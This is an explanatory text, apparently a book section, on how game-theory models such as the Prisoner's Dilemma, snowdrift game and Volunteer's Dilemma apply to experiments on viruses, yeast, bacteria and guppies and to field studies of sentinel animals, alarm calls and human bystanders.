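Microbes reproduce within hours, so researchers can observe how payoffs affect reproduction, which they can't do in experiments with people. Experiments have found both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a game with a stable mixture of strategies in one virus, and yeast can shift between these two games when its food changes. None of the microbes fits the basic Volunteer's Dilemma exactly, and guppies responded to group size in the opposite way from what it predicts.

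### Telling the games apart

Many microbes make substances that their neighbours can also use. To find out which game describes this interaction, a researcher grows a strain that makes such a substance together with one that doesn't, then counts both. Repeating this with different starting proportions shows whether each strain increases its share when it is rare.

| Non-producers when rare | Non-producers when common | Result | Type of game |
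|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | Non-producers take over | Prisoner's Dilemma, if everyone ends up worse off |
| Gain | Lose | Stable mixture | Volunteer's Dilemma, snowdrift and similar games |
| Lose | Lose | Producers take over | No dilemma |
| Lose | Gain | The strain with a large enough head start takes over | Stag hunt |

For a mixture to be stable, the share of non-producers must fall when they are common, not just rise more slowly. Experiments also need to include intermediate starting shares, because in games that need several volunteers, very rare producers can die out even though a stable mixture exists. A stable mixture isn't enough to identify the Volunteer's Dilemma, since many games in which the benefit levels off produce one. Identifying it also requires evidence about group size and how the benefit changes with the number of producers.

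### A virus in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Phi-6 is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. When several phages infect the same cell, they share the proteins that their genes produce, so a phage can gain by contributing less and taking more.

*Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) describes how Paul Turner and Lin Chao let the virus evolve for 250 generations. Three populations had an average of five phages per bacterial cell, and three had 0.002. If phages enter cells at random, fewer than 1 per cent (e^(−5)) of phages in the crowded populations have a cell to themselves, compared with 99.8 per cent in the sparse ones. The crowded populations became fitter when phages shared cells but did poorly when each phage infected a cell alone.

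In 1999 Turner and Chao measured the payoffs for ΦH2, a phage from a crowded population. They mixed it with its ancestor at five starting frequencies, from 10 to 90 per cent, again with five phages per cell. They estimated its fitness at 1.99 times the ancestor's when ΦH2 is very rare and so nearly always shares a cell with ancestors. The estimate was still 1.28 times the ancestor's when ΦH2 is very common and both types nearly always share cells with it.

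To measure how well ΦH2 does with its own kind, which these ratios don't show, Turner and Chao let the two types enter separate bacteria before mixing the bacteria, so that no cell contained both. ΦH2 then had a fitness of 0.83, relative to 1 for the ancestor. Dividing 0.83 by 1.28 gives 0.65 for an ancestor surrounded by ΦH2, which completes the table.

| | Shares a cell with ancestors | Shares a cell with ΦH2 |
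|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 0.65 |
| ΦH2 | 1.99 | 0.83 |

This is the order of payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma (1.99 > 1 > 0.83 > 0.65). ΦH2 does better than the ancestor whether surrounded by ancestors or by its own type, so it takes over, and the population ends up 17 per cent less fit than one made up of ancestors. The highest and lowest ratios are extrapolations, since neither type was ever completely alone in the mixtures, but ΦH2 also did better at every starting share that Turner and Chao tested.

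The result depends on the kind of cheat. Many viruses produce defective interfering particles, which have lost most of their protein-coding genes and can reproduce only in cells that also contain a complete virus. A population made up only of these particles has a fitness of zero, so complete viruses can always invade it and the two coexist. ΦH2, by contrast, still makes all the proteins it needs to reproduce alone, though it produces fewer offspring.

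How ΦH2 cheats is still uncertain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it may be poor at making the protein shells that carry its genome but good at getting its genome into shells that other phages help to make. Preliminary data link its poor performance when it infects a cell alone to one of its three genome segments, but nobody has shown that this segment also gives it the advantage in shared cells.

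### How the virus escaped

In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003), Turner and Chao let the ancestral phage evolve under strictly clonal conditions, so that each phage shared its cell only with its own descendants. Under these conditions, a phage that contributes less harms only its own relatives, so selection favours cooperation. When the resulting cooperators competed against selfish phages, the measured payoffs predicted a stable mixture of the two.

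Selfish phages would therefore persist, so the escape was only partial. This also shows that the payoffs depend on which two strains are competing, so a biologist can't say that phi-6 "plays the Prisoner's Dilemma" without naming the strains. The original result was also temporary. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* reports that by generation 300, phages from the crowded and sparse populations were equally fit in both environments.

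Co-infecting phages also interact in groups, but the table treats them as pairs. *Collective action in an RNA virus* argues that a better model would let each phage choose how much to contribute to its group, instead of only whether to cooperate or defect.

Chao and Elena (2017), in *Nonlinear trade-offs allow the cooperation game to evolve from Prisoner's Dilemma*, model viruses that divide their effort between copying their own genomes and making shared proteins. New viruses need both, so a group produces the most new viruses when every member splits its effort equally between the two tasks. Selection leads to this split when a virus is alone or in a pair, but in a group of m ≥ 3 it reduces the share spent on proteins to 1/m. Cooperators that split their effort equally then face a Prisoner's Dilemma against these more selfish viruses.

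The game changes if a virus that makes no proteins can also discard the genes for them. Its genome is then shorter and copies faster. Such a virus can invade if its copying rate, compared with that of a full-length virus that puts all its effort into copying, exceeds

1 + 1/(m(m − 2)).

It therefore has to copy itself 33 per cent faster in groups of three, but only about 2 per cent faster in groups of eight. Once it spreads, the remaining viruses evolve to make more protein, and the population splits into coexisting extreme defectors and extreme cooperators. In the paper's example with groups of eight, a lone cooperator among extreme defectors earns 0.001, while a group of only extreme defectors earns nothing. This small difference turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a snowdrift game.

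### Yeast that digest sugar outside the cell

Baker's yeast can live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits it into the simpler sugars glucose and fructose. The splitting happens near the cell wall, and a producer captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar it releases, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on yeast experiments. The rest drifts away to cells that may not have made any invertase.

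Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden (2009) grew producers together with a mutant strain that couldn't make invertase. Non-producers invaded populations of producers, and over a wide range of conditions producers also invaded populations of non-producers. Cultures that started with different proportions of the two strains settled at the same mixture, so Gore and colleagues called the interaction a snowdrift game.

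A calculation with invented numbers shows how a private share of 1 per cent can have this effect. Suppose each producer releases 100 units of sugar, keeps 1 and loses the other 99 to a pool that all cells share equally. If a fraction x of the cells are producers, non-producers get 99x units each and producers get 99x + 1. Let growth be s/(s + 1) for a cell that gets s units, so the first few units matter most. Suppose also that making invertase reduces growth by 0.05.

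When producers are very rare, they grow at 0.45 and non-producers barely grow at all, because the private unit adds a lot to a starving cell's growth. When nearly every cell is a producer, cells are well fed and the private unit adds almost nothing, so producers grow at 0.94 and non-producers at 0.99. The two grow equally fast, at 0.75, when about 3 per cent of cells are producers.

If growth rose in a straight line instead, reaching 1 at 100 units, the private unit would always add 0.01. This is less than the cost of 0.05, so producers would die out, as in the linear public goods game.

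Gore and colleagues changed the outcome in both of the ways this calculation suggests. They raised the cost of producing by limiting histidine, a nutrient their producer strain couldn't make, and in other cultures they added glucose, which feeds non-producers directly. Both changes favoured non-producers, and with a high enough cost and enough glucose, producers could no longer persist. In the invented example, raising the cost from 0.05 to 0.17 cuts the share of producers from 3 to 1 per cent, and giving every cell more than 3 units of free glucose eliminates them. The same two strains can therefore play either a snowdrift game or a Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on how much histidine and glucose they are given.

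Normal yeast cells also make less invertase when glucose is plentiful. They produce it when their neighbors don't and hold back when their neighbors do, which is the best reply in a snowdrift game or a two-player Volunteer's Dilemma.

Later work supports the importance of the private share. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* uses a computer model of yeast metabolism in which producers dominate, coexist with non-producers or disappear, depending on the cost of invertase and the fraction of sugar they capture. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, cooperation spread in a microbial population when cooperators kept more of the resource for themselves.

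### Archetti's reclassification

Archetti's objection to treating collective interactions as two-player games applies to both the phage and the yeast. He considers both cases Volunteer's Dilemmas because the phage's replication enzymes and the yeast's invertase benefit a whole group. But a collective game can still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the number of players doesn't determine the order of the payoffs.

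The payoffs in the 1999 phage experiment count against Archetti's description of it as a Volunteer's Dilemma. In that game, a lone volunteer among non-volunteers does better than they do, at least when there are many separate groups. But the ancestral phage, which would be the volunteer, had a fitness of 0.65 among ΦH2, compared with 0.83 for ΦH2 itself. Groups of ΦH2 also still produce the shared good, because every member makes some of the proteins. Archetti's description fits defective interfering particles better, because they can't reproduce at all unless another virus provides what they lack.

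Yeast seems to be a better case because each strain invades when rare, but the basic Volunteer's Dilemma doesn't explain why this happens in a well-mixed flask. All the cells draw on the same pool of sugar, so the flask resembles the single-group population described earlier, where non-volunteers always earn c more than volunteers. Without their private share, producers in the example above would always grow 0.05 more slowly than non-producers and would die out. Volunteers in the standard game persist without a private share only because they also compete with members of groups that lack the good.

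The good isn't all-or-nothing either, since more invertase means more sugar. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* that non-producers don't depend on it completely, since they can also take up sucrose directly. But they also found that a mixture of producers and non-producers can do better as a group than producers alone. This supports one part of the comparison with the Volunteer's Dilemma, where a group does best when not everyone volunteers.

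Yeast would be more accurately described as playing a "nonlinear public goods game with a private share" than a "snowdrift" game or a "Volunteer's Dilemma". An experiment could test how much small groups matter by dividing the yeast among many droplets with a few cells in each, letting them grow, and then pooling and redistributing them. If producers could persist in this setup without a private share, their advantage would have to come from competition between groups, as it does in Archetti's model.

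### Bacteria that need a minimum dose of toxin

The crystal toxin made by *Bacillus thuringiensis* comes closer to an all-or-nothing good. Insects swallow the bacterium's spores, and the bacteria use the toxin to perforate the gut and invade the body. If there is too little toxin, none of them get in, and once they are in, more toxin brings no further benefit. The toxin can make up as much as 35 per cent of a cell's dry mass, and cells that don't make it produce about 30 per cent more spores on average.

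*Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* models this with two formulas. In its main example, the chance of infecting the insect is

1/(1 + e^(2 − total toxin)),

so a total of 2 units succeeds half the time. A cell that makes y units of toxin then grows at a rate of 1 − 2y/3. Its fitness is the chance of infection multiplied by its growth.

Cells in this model can make any amount of toxin, and selection favours making slightly more as long as

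[1 + r(n − 1)] × (chance that infection fails) × (the cell's growth rate) > 2/3.

The term in square brackets is the same as in Archetti's formula for relatives. Setting the two sides equal gives the stable amounts in the next table.

| Cells per insect | Toxin per cell, r = 0 | Chance of infection, r = 0 | Toxin per cell, r = 0.25 | Chance of infection, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 16% | 0.31 | 16% |
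| 3 | 0.23 | 21% | 0.47 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 25% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 28% | 0.31 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 31% | 0.19 | 87% |

Unrelated cells make less toxin in larger groups, as in the basic Volunteer's Dilemma. Among relatives, production first rises with group size, because a few cells together can get close to the required dose, and then falls, because many cells can reach it with less effort each. In both cases, larger groups infect the insect more often, whereas in the basic game they fail more often. One reason is that every cell contributes a little, so a group never fails because all its members happened to hold back. Another is that cells in large groups keep more of their growth, which benefits them only if the infection succeeds.

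#### Producers and cheats

A second version of the model has only two types, producers that make a fixed 0.17 units and cheats that make none. A lone producer among cheats has about 3 per cent higher fitness than the cheats. Whether cheats can also invade depends on group size. In groups of five, a lone cheat among producers has about 1 per cent lower fitness than the producers, but in groups of ten its fitness is about 2 per cent higher. Cheats therefore have a better chance of persisting in insects that swallow more spores.

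The smooth infection curve helps rare producers. Under this curve, a group with no toxin has a 12 per cent chance of infecting the insect, and a single producer raises this to 14 per cent. If infection strictly required 2 units of toxin, it would take twelve producers, and a lone producer would use resources on toxin without any benefit. As in other games that need several volunteers, rare producers could then spread only if they met each other more often than by chance, for example because spores from the same dead insect stay together.

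In the model, strong clumping always hurts cheats, but partial clumping can help them in groups of ten, because groups with many producers make more toxin than they need and the cheats among them benefit from the surplus. In a linear public goods game, partial clumping would instead reduce the cheats' relative fitness.

The paper reports no new experiment, but it cites field experiments by Ben Raymond and colleagues (2012), in which cheats did relatively better when they were rarer and when bacteria were denser. Cheats and toxin producers also coexist in natural populations. These findings agree with the model, but they were already known when it was built. Coexistence might also occur because the toxin genes often sit on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can lose, so new cheats may keep appearing even where selection removes them. A stronger test would be to let the bacteria evolve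 with different numbers of spores per insect and see whether toxin production peaks at an intermediate number.

### Guppies inspecting a predator

Small fish sometimes leave their shoal to approach a predator. The inspector risks its life, but the others may learn from its behaviour whether the predator is dangerous. If one inspector can inform the whole shoal, inspection is a Volunteer's Dilemma, and each fish should inspect less often in a larger group. With b/c = 3.33, as in the running example, increasing the shoal from five fish to twenty would reduce the share of volunteers from 26 to 6 per cent.

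*Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test* (Padget, Fawcett and Darden, 2023) reports a test of this prediction, which the researchers registered before collecting their data. They observed fifteen groups of 5, 10 or 20 female Trinidadian guppies in a shallow pool. After half an hour, a screen lifted to reveal a moving clay model of a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies. The researchers recorded every fish with cameras and tracking software, and counted an approach to within 30 centimetres of the model as an inspection.

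Over seven minutes, fish in groups of twenty each made about seven more inspections than fish in groups of ten and about six more than fish in groups of five. The evidence was moderate for the first difference and weak for the second. Groups of five and ten hardly differed.

The fish in large groups also seemed less afraid. While the predator was visible, the share of time they spent hiding was 23 percentage points lower than for fish in groups of ten. Before it appeared, hiding time didn't depend on group size.

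"More cooperation" here means more frequent inspections. Padget and colleagues found no clear differences in how long each inspection lasted, how close the fish came or how much of their time they spent inspecting. The experiment also couldn't show whether larger groups were better informed about the predator, which would be the closest equivalent to the model's success rate.

#### What differs from the model

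Guppies may share the cost of volunteering, unlike volunteers in the basic game. They often inspected together, in parties that averaged about 2.5 fish in groups of five and 5.5 in groups of twenty. A predator can catch only one fish at a time, so inspecting together should be safer. But in the cost-sharing models described earlier, each individual still volunteers less in a larger group. Padget and colleagues note that individuals would volunteer more in larger groups if group size itself reduced the cost for every volunteer, however many others volunteered, but they doubt that this is realistic.

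Several fish may also gather better information than one, or pass it on faster. In that case the benefit keeps rising after the first volunteer, and larger groups can favour more inspection. Differences in boldness could have a similar effect. A group of twenty is more likely than a group of five to include an unusually bold fish, and because guppies tend to follow each other, that fish can lead others to inspect.

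The experiment may not have changed the number of players, either. The fish split into smaller shoals of about the same size whether the pool held five, ten or twenty. If each shoal plays its own game, n barely changed. That would explain why volunteering didn't fall, but not why it rose. The pools were all the same size, so the larger groups were also more crowded. An experiment that varied the size of the pool along with the number of fish could separate the effect of group size from that of crowding.

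Predator inspection may also involve both games. Earlier research mostly treated it as a Prisoner's Dilemma between fish already approaching the predator, since each is safer if it lets its companion go first. Padget and colleagues propose that the decision to leave the shoal is a Volunteer's Dilemma, which a Prisoner's Dilemma may then follow. Group size affected how often fish set out but had no clear effect on what they did near the predator, so the two decisions may well depend on different cues. To test the role of fear, the researchers suggest changing how dangerous the situation seems while keeping the group the same, for example by clouding the water or adding guppies' chemical alarm signals.

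## Field observations of animals and of human bystanders

Researchers don't set the payoffs in field studies, so they infer the game from what animals and people do. Sentinels and alarm callers often hold back when another animal has already acted, as the Volunteer's Dilemma predicts, but it is much less clear that acting has any downside for them. In camera footage of street conflicts, at least one bystander steps in during about nine out of ten conflicts. This is more likely in larger crowds, an increase that the mixed equilibrium doesn't predict.

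### What has to be measured

A behaviour fits the basic game only if it meets three conditions. First, volunteering must have a cost, such as lost feeding time or a greater risk of attack. If acting brings a private gain that outweighs the cost, everyone should act and there is no dilemma. Second, the benefit must reach the whole group, including the volunteer, and be worth more to the volunteer than the cost. If it reaches only the others, the act is a donation, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Third, a second volunteer must add little. If every volunteer adds the same amount, the game is a linear public goods game, and if one volunteer achieves nothing alone, it is a threshold game.

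An animal should therefore act when alone but not when a companion is already acting. Other explanations of guarding and alarm calling predict different combinations of behavior in these two cases.

| Explanation | Animal on its own | Another animal is already acting |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Acts | Holds back |
| Direct self-protection | Acts | Still acts if its own gain exceeds the cost |
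| Kin selection alone | Does not act | Holds back if one act is enough |
| Signalling of quality | Does not act without an audience | Acts, or tries to take over |
| Joint defence | Does not act | Joins in |

Joint defence includes mobbing, in which several animals harass a predator together. According to *Social environment predicts alarm calling in Eurasian magpies*, if joint defence explains alarm calls, animals should call mainly when others are nearby and respond together. In a Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, each animal is less likely to call when others are nearby.

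### Meerkat sentinels

Meerkats are small mongooses that dig for food in the Kalahari Desert and can't watch for predators while they dig. One of them often climbs to a raised position to keep watch and calls to signal that it is on guard. In *Discrete call types referring to predation risk*, Rauber and Manser (2017) played back the most common of these calls, and the rest of the group foraged more and kept watch less. The calls therefore benefit the others even when no predator appears.

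The cost of guarding is harder to establish. *Sociable sentinels* (2018) lists a higher risk of predation as a potential one for guards in general. But Tim Clutton-Brock and colleagues reported in 1999 that in more than 2,000 hours of observation they never saw a predator attack a meerkat on raised guard. Guards chose safe sites and were usually the first to spot a predator. Short (2021) reproduces much of the 1999 study's data in *Guarding Behavior in Meerkats*, a teaching case.

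This doesn't show the risk is zero. With no attacks in 2,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 670 hours (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Meerkats forage for five to eight hours a day, so the data are consistent with a group losing a guard every three or four months. The game also depends on whether guarding is more dangerous than foraging, and a digging meerkat may well be in greater danger than a guard.

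Guards lose feeding time. Clutton-Brock and colleagues fed some animals 25 grams of hard-boiled egg, daily for 30 days in one experiment, and the fed animals guarded more than unfed ones. This suggests that hunger raises the cost of guarding. The result also counts against the mixed equilibrium for unequal players, in which a player whose cost falls volunteers no more often than before, and less often if the group has three or more players. It fits an equilibrium in which the animal with the lowest cost volunteers, but it fits self-protection equally well, since a full animal has less reason to forage and can look after its own safety.

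Solitary meerkats also guard, so guarding must benefit the guard itself. The Volunteer's Dilemma predicts this, because b exceeds c for a player with nobody to rely on, although the behavior is often taken as evidence against cooperation. The game also predicts that group members will leave much of the guarding to others, but Short reports that solitary meerkats guard for as much time as group members do. Solitary animals may be hungrier or in worse condition, though, which would reduce their guarding.

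Guards also share the work differently than they would in the mixed equilibrium. According to figures in *The sentinel behaviour of Arabian babbler floaters* (Ostreiher and Heifetz, 2017), a meerkat group has a sentinel for 55.6 per cent of its foraging time. If twelve meerkats reached this figure by guarding independently, each would guard 6.5 per cent of the time, and two or more would be on guard together for a third of the guarded time. But sentinel species usually have only one guard at a time. The animals must be responding to each other, or to something that affects them differently, such as hunger.

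They also do not share the work equally. *Experience of the signaller explains the use of social versus personal information* reports that individuals did between 1 and 53 per cent of their group's guarding, with a mean of 8.3 per cent. They follow no regular rota, although individuals seldom guard twice in a row.

#### Guarding for the sake of others

Peter Santema and Tim Clutton-Brock watched non-breeding meerkat helpers just before and just after the dominant female's pups joined the group on foraging trips. The University of Cambridge's *Research suggests meerkat predator-scanning behaviour is altruistic* reports that the helpers became more vigilant as soon as the pups arrived. Self-protection alone doesn't readily explain this, unless pups attract predators and so make foraging more dangerous for everyone.

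A Volunteer's Dilemma among relatives explains why animals would guard more when the group has pups. Pups too young to guard add beneficiaries without adding potential volunteers, so each act of guarding does more for the guard's relatives. Kin selection would then increase volunteering without being the only reason for it. Ostreiher and Heifetz cite evidence that well-fed Florida scrub jays, which also post sentinels, guard more even with no relatives nearby.

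### Arabian babblers

Arabian babblers are songbirds that live in territorial groups of 2 to 20. Some birds leave their group or are driven out, and then live alone in other groups' territories. Ostreiher and Heifetz followed 38 of these "floaters" in southern Israel and compared 12 hours of observation of each bird with 12 hours from when it had lived in a group.

| | In a group | Alone |
|---|---|---|
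| Minutes on guard per hour, all birds | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Minutes on guard per hour, dominant birds | 15.9 | 8.6 |
| Minutes on guard per hour, subordinate birds | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Series of alarm calls, all birds | 348 | 261 |

All 38 floaters guarded when alone, and they made alarm calls about once every 15 minutes on guard, the same rate as in a group. Because a floater has nobody to warn, Ostreiher and Heifetz conclude that the calls mainly signal to the predator that the bird has seen it and that an attack is unlikely to succeed. Groupmates that hear the call and escape benefit incidentally.

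The floaters guarded about a quarter less than they had in their groups, although the Volunteer's Dilemma predicts that a lone individual will guard more. This is weak evidence against the model because the move also changed the drawbacks of guarding. A floater on a treetop is visible to the territory's owners, who chase intruders away, and it may need longer to find food in an unfamiliar place.

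Dominant birds guarded much more than subordinates in groups but hardly more when alone, so group life must give them another reason to guard. They have the most to lose from rivals, and guarding lets them watch for intruders. *Sexually selected sentinels?* argues for a similar role in competition between males. Amotz Zahavi and colleagues instead propose that guarding raises a babbler's prestige. Their *Competition over guarding in the Arabian babbler (Turdoides squamiceps), a cooperative breeder* treats guarding as something birds compete to do, whereas nobody would compete to volunteer in the basic Volunteer's Dilemma. To separate the two explanations, experiments would have to vary the threat from rivals and the presence of groupmates independently.

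#### Do babblers randomize?

When a sentinel's alarm warns of a bird of prey, each Arabian babbler must immediately flee to shelter or stay exposed and call at the raptor. If enough birds call, the raptor will probably give up. *Do Arabian babblers play mixed strategies in a “volunteer's dilemma”?* (2021) treats this as a variant of the Volunteer's Dilemma and tests whether the birds choose independently, as they should in its mixed equilibrium. For example, if two birds each call half the time, both should call on a quarter of occasions. A much higher or lower figure would mean their choices are linked.

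The birds' choices between calling and fleeing were not independent in natural conditions, but a field experiment with recorded alarm calls did not reject independence. This may be because real raptors differ in distance and direction, so several birds respond to the same sight, while a recording gives them only the sound. The experimental result is compatible with mixed strategies but doesn't establish them, because birds that each had a fixed tendency to call, whatever the payoffs, could produce the same result. A mixed-strategy equilibrium also requires calling and fleeing to have equal expected payoffs, which would be far harder to measure.

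If it takes more than one caller to deter the raptor, the game has a threshold above 1, and a bird that expects no help should flee.

### Monkeys and snakes

Sooty mangabeys are monkeys that travel through the forests of Côte d'Ivoire, often in groups of more than 100. Vipers on the forest floor don't hunt them but can kill a monkey that steps on one. For *Snake alarm calls as a public good in sooty mangabeys* (2019), Mielke, Crockford and Wittig hid model vipers where a wild group would pass and filmed each monkey that came close enough to see one. They ran two to four experiments a month for a year, according to the Max Planck Society's *Monkeys inform about threats* (2019).

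Monkeys were more likely to call when fewer others were present and when they had heard no alarm before arriving. Callers rarely overlapped. Most gave one or two calls and moved on, while a few individuals called at almost every snake. Mielke and colleagues found no sign that monkeys called specifically to warn relatives, allies or individuals unaware of the snake.

This is the closest match in the field to the game's central prediction, that individuals act when nobody else has. But the monkeys arrive one after another and can hear whether another has called, so they can avoid both duplicate calls and having nobody call much better than players at the mixed equilibrium, who choose simultaneously. The number of monkeys near the snake also isn't quite the group size n, because those still on their way benefit from the call too.

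The comparison with the volunteer's dilemma is weakest on the caller's own benefit. A monkey that has seen the snake is already safe from it, and calling takes time and may expose it to other dangers. It gains only if the survival of others is valuable to it; otherwise the call is a donation that leaves it worse off. Suppose fifty monkeys have yet to pass, their average relatedness to the caller is 0.02, and each gains equally from the call. Their combined gain then counts as much as the same gain to the caller (50 × 0.02 = 1), so kin selection could favour calling even if no close relative is nearby. The caller could also benefit if the monkeys it warns later help to defend the territory.

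Later work makes the role of allies less clear. *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling* reports another experiment with model vipers, in which monkeys again called more when the audience was small and when they had heard no earlier call. But monkeys that found the snake themselves also called more when socially important individuals were present, which suggests a concern for particular companions that the 2019 experiments had not found.

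The response to earlier calls also differs between species. In *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos*, Girard-Buttoz, Surbeck and colleagues (2020) presented viper models to 82 apes. Chimpanzees called more if they had not already heard a call, as expected in a Volunteer's Dilemma. Bonobos, a closely related species, called more if they had already heard one.

### What a single sentinel does and doesn't reveal

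A fully cooperative group can have a lone sentinel watching while the others feed, even though the sentinel looks like a volunteer among free riders. In *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups*, Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2026) model animals that choose how vigilant to be. All the animals benefit from the group's total vigilance, but each bears the burden of its own.

Whether one animal keeps watch or several share the task depends on how the cost rises with effort. Climbing a tree has a high cost, but watching more carefully from the top adds little to it. In an open field, an occasional glance has a low cost, but constant watching leaves no time to eat. Suppose the group needs two units of vigilance, which in the model gives it an 86 per cent chance of detecting a predator. With one of the paper's cost curves for a habitat with a vantage point, one animal can provide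 both units at a cost of 0.86, while two animals providing one unit each have a total cost of 1.26. With a curve for open ground, the total is 6.4 for one animal and 3.4 for two. Sentinels therefore appear where there are vantage points and shared watching appears elsewhere, whether the animals maximize their own fitness or the group's average.

Turn-taking isn't evidence of an agreement either. When Pilgrim and colleagues made vigilance more harmful to hungry animals, their simulated sentinels guarded until they ran low on energy and a better-fed animal took over. An earlier game-theoretic model by Peter Bednekoff also explains sentinels by self-interest. Ostreiher, Mundry and Heifetz, in *On the self-regulation of sentinel activity among Arabian babbler groupmates*, describe it as a trade-off between the need to forage and the advantage of detecting danger early. The model also predicts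 that an animal will stop guarding when another sentinel can give the warning. Self-protection therefore conflicts with the Volunteer's Dilemma as an explanation only if guarding benefits the guard, on balance, even while another animal is doing it.

*Multiple Sentinels in a Cooperative Breeder Synchronize Rather Than Coordinate Gazing* found that Florida scrub jays seemed to perceive less danger when another sentinel was present, but bouts with several sentinels were uncommon. A second sentinel therefore has some benefit, but apparently not enough to be worth the lost foraging in most cases. Archetti suggests that these jays avoid the mixed equilibrium because their groups contain non-breeding helpers, which are the obvious candidates to stand guard.

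### The Genovese murder

The best-known story about human bystanders is largely wrong. In March 1964, Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York. Two weeks later the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched for more than half an hour as he attacked her three times, and that nobody had called the police until she was dead. The story prompted Darley and Latané's research on staged emergencies.

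*The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) compares the story with the trial transcripts and other legal documents. Five neighbours testified. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One saw the two standing close together and went back to bed. Another shouted, and Moseley ran off. Genovese then got up and walked round the corner of the building, out of the witnesses' sight. Moseley's second and final attack took place in a stairwell, where only one known witness could have seen it.

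Some neighbours may also have called the police early on. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, swore that his father had telephoned after the first attack, and other residents made similar claims. These accounts came decades later and aren't conclusive. The prosecutor Charles Skoller thought that more than 38 people might have heard the screams, but he said that investigators found only about half a dozen usable witnesses who had seen what was happening. In 2016 the *Times* called its own reporting "flawed", according to Lumen Learning's *The Bystander Effect and Altruism*.

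The correction removes the most famous example of a large group in which everyone left helping to someone else, but Manning and colleagues stress that it doesn't refute the bystander effect, which rests on experiments. It is also unclear whether the neighbours were in a Volunteer's Dilemma. In the game, everyone knows what happens if nobody acts, whereas a neighbour who saw a couple standing together, or saw the attacker flee and the victim walk away, had reason to think that no more help was needed.

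### Conflicts on street cameras

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues measured how often victims of public conflicts get help. They analysed 219 recordings of conflicts, from arguments to serious violence, in Lancaster (95), Amsterdam (63) and Cape Town (61). An intervention could be a calming gesture or touch, blocking or pulling away an aggressor, consoling a victim or helping an injured person.

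At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts. On average, 16 bystanders were present and almost four of them intervened. The researchers found no evidence of a difference between the three countries. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18).

If we treat each conflict as a Volunteer's Dilemma with 16 players, the failure rate of 9.1 per cent matches the mixed equilibrium at a b/c of about 9.5. The same ratio can't explain the effect of crowd size. The next table starts from the overall failure rate and shows the effect of adding ten bystanders. The per-person rates assume that people decide independently.

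| | 16 bystanders | 26 bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, mixed equilibrium | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| Failures, from the camera study's odds | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| Each person intervenes, mixed equilibrium | 14% | 9% |
| Each person intervenes, implied by the failure rate above | 14% | 12% |

The last row shows that victims could get help more often in larger crowds even if each individual became less willing to help. Philpot and colleagues didn't test individual willingness, so their result is compatible with the bystander effect. But as in the laboratory games, the predicted rise in failures doesn't appear.

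However, the footage doesn't fit well with the assumption that bystanders decide independently. Almost four interveners among 16 bystanders is a rate of 23 per cent per person. If people decided independently at that rate, only about 1.5 per cent of groups of 16 would have no intervener, but the observed rate is six times as high. Differences in crowd size and in the seriousness of the conflicts must explain part of the gap. People may also follow each other, so that one intervention leads to several more and some conflicts get none.

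It is doubtful that these conflicts meet the conditions for a Volunteer's Dilemma. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of camera research, reports that interveners run a low risk of becoming victims themselves and that success depends on larger numbers and coordination among bystanders. A second volunteer can therefore add a great deal, and unlike in the basic game, each helper may make the next one more effective. That would help to explain why, as *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes, the presence of others can make an individual more likely to intervene in violent or dangerous emergencies.

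The study by Philpot and colleagues has several limitations. They counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, including any friends, who have a personal stake in the outcome. They also counted interventions whether or not they worked. The cameras covered city centres with many bars, and the recordings had no sound, so they did not capture spoken appeals. A more serious fight might also attract both a larger crowd and more helpers, without one causing the other.

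### Why many games fit the same behaviour

Observers can usually measure how often individuals act, but not b or c. For any failure rate between 0 and 100 per cent, some value of c/b makes the mixed equilibrium fit exactly, so matching a single rate is no evidence that individuals are playing a volunteer's dilemma. The estimate of b/c also depends heavily on how researchers collect their data. Philpot and colleagues cite an earlier study of official case files in which bystanders tried to mediate in only 10.8 per cent of assaults. For groups of 16, that rate would imply a b/c of about 1.1 instead of 9.5.

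Measuring the payoffs directly is difficult because they come in different units. A sentinel loses minutes of feeding and slightly lowers its risk of death, and researchers have to convert both into surviving offspring to tell whether b exceeds c. For human bystanders, b includes how much they care about a stranger. Observers also cannot see beliefs. A monkey that stays silent may be relying on others to call, may have heard a call that the observer missed, or may not have noticed the snake.

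Field experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing one condition at a time. Researchers can provide extra food, which lowers the cost of guarding, or play a recorded call to signal that another animal has already acted. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest adding or removing raised perches, and measuring how much food an animal finds at each level of vigilance. Researchers can't run such experiments on street violence, so they have to compare conflicts that differ in many ways at once.
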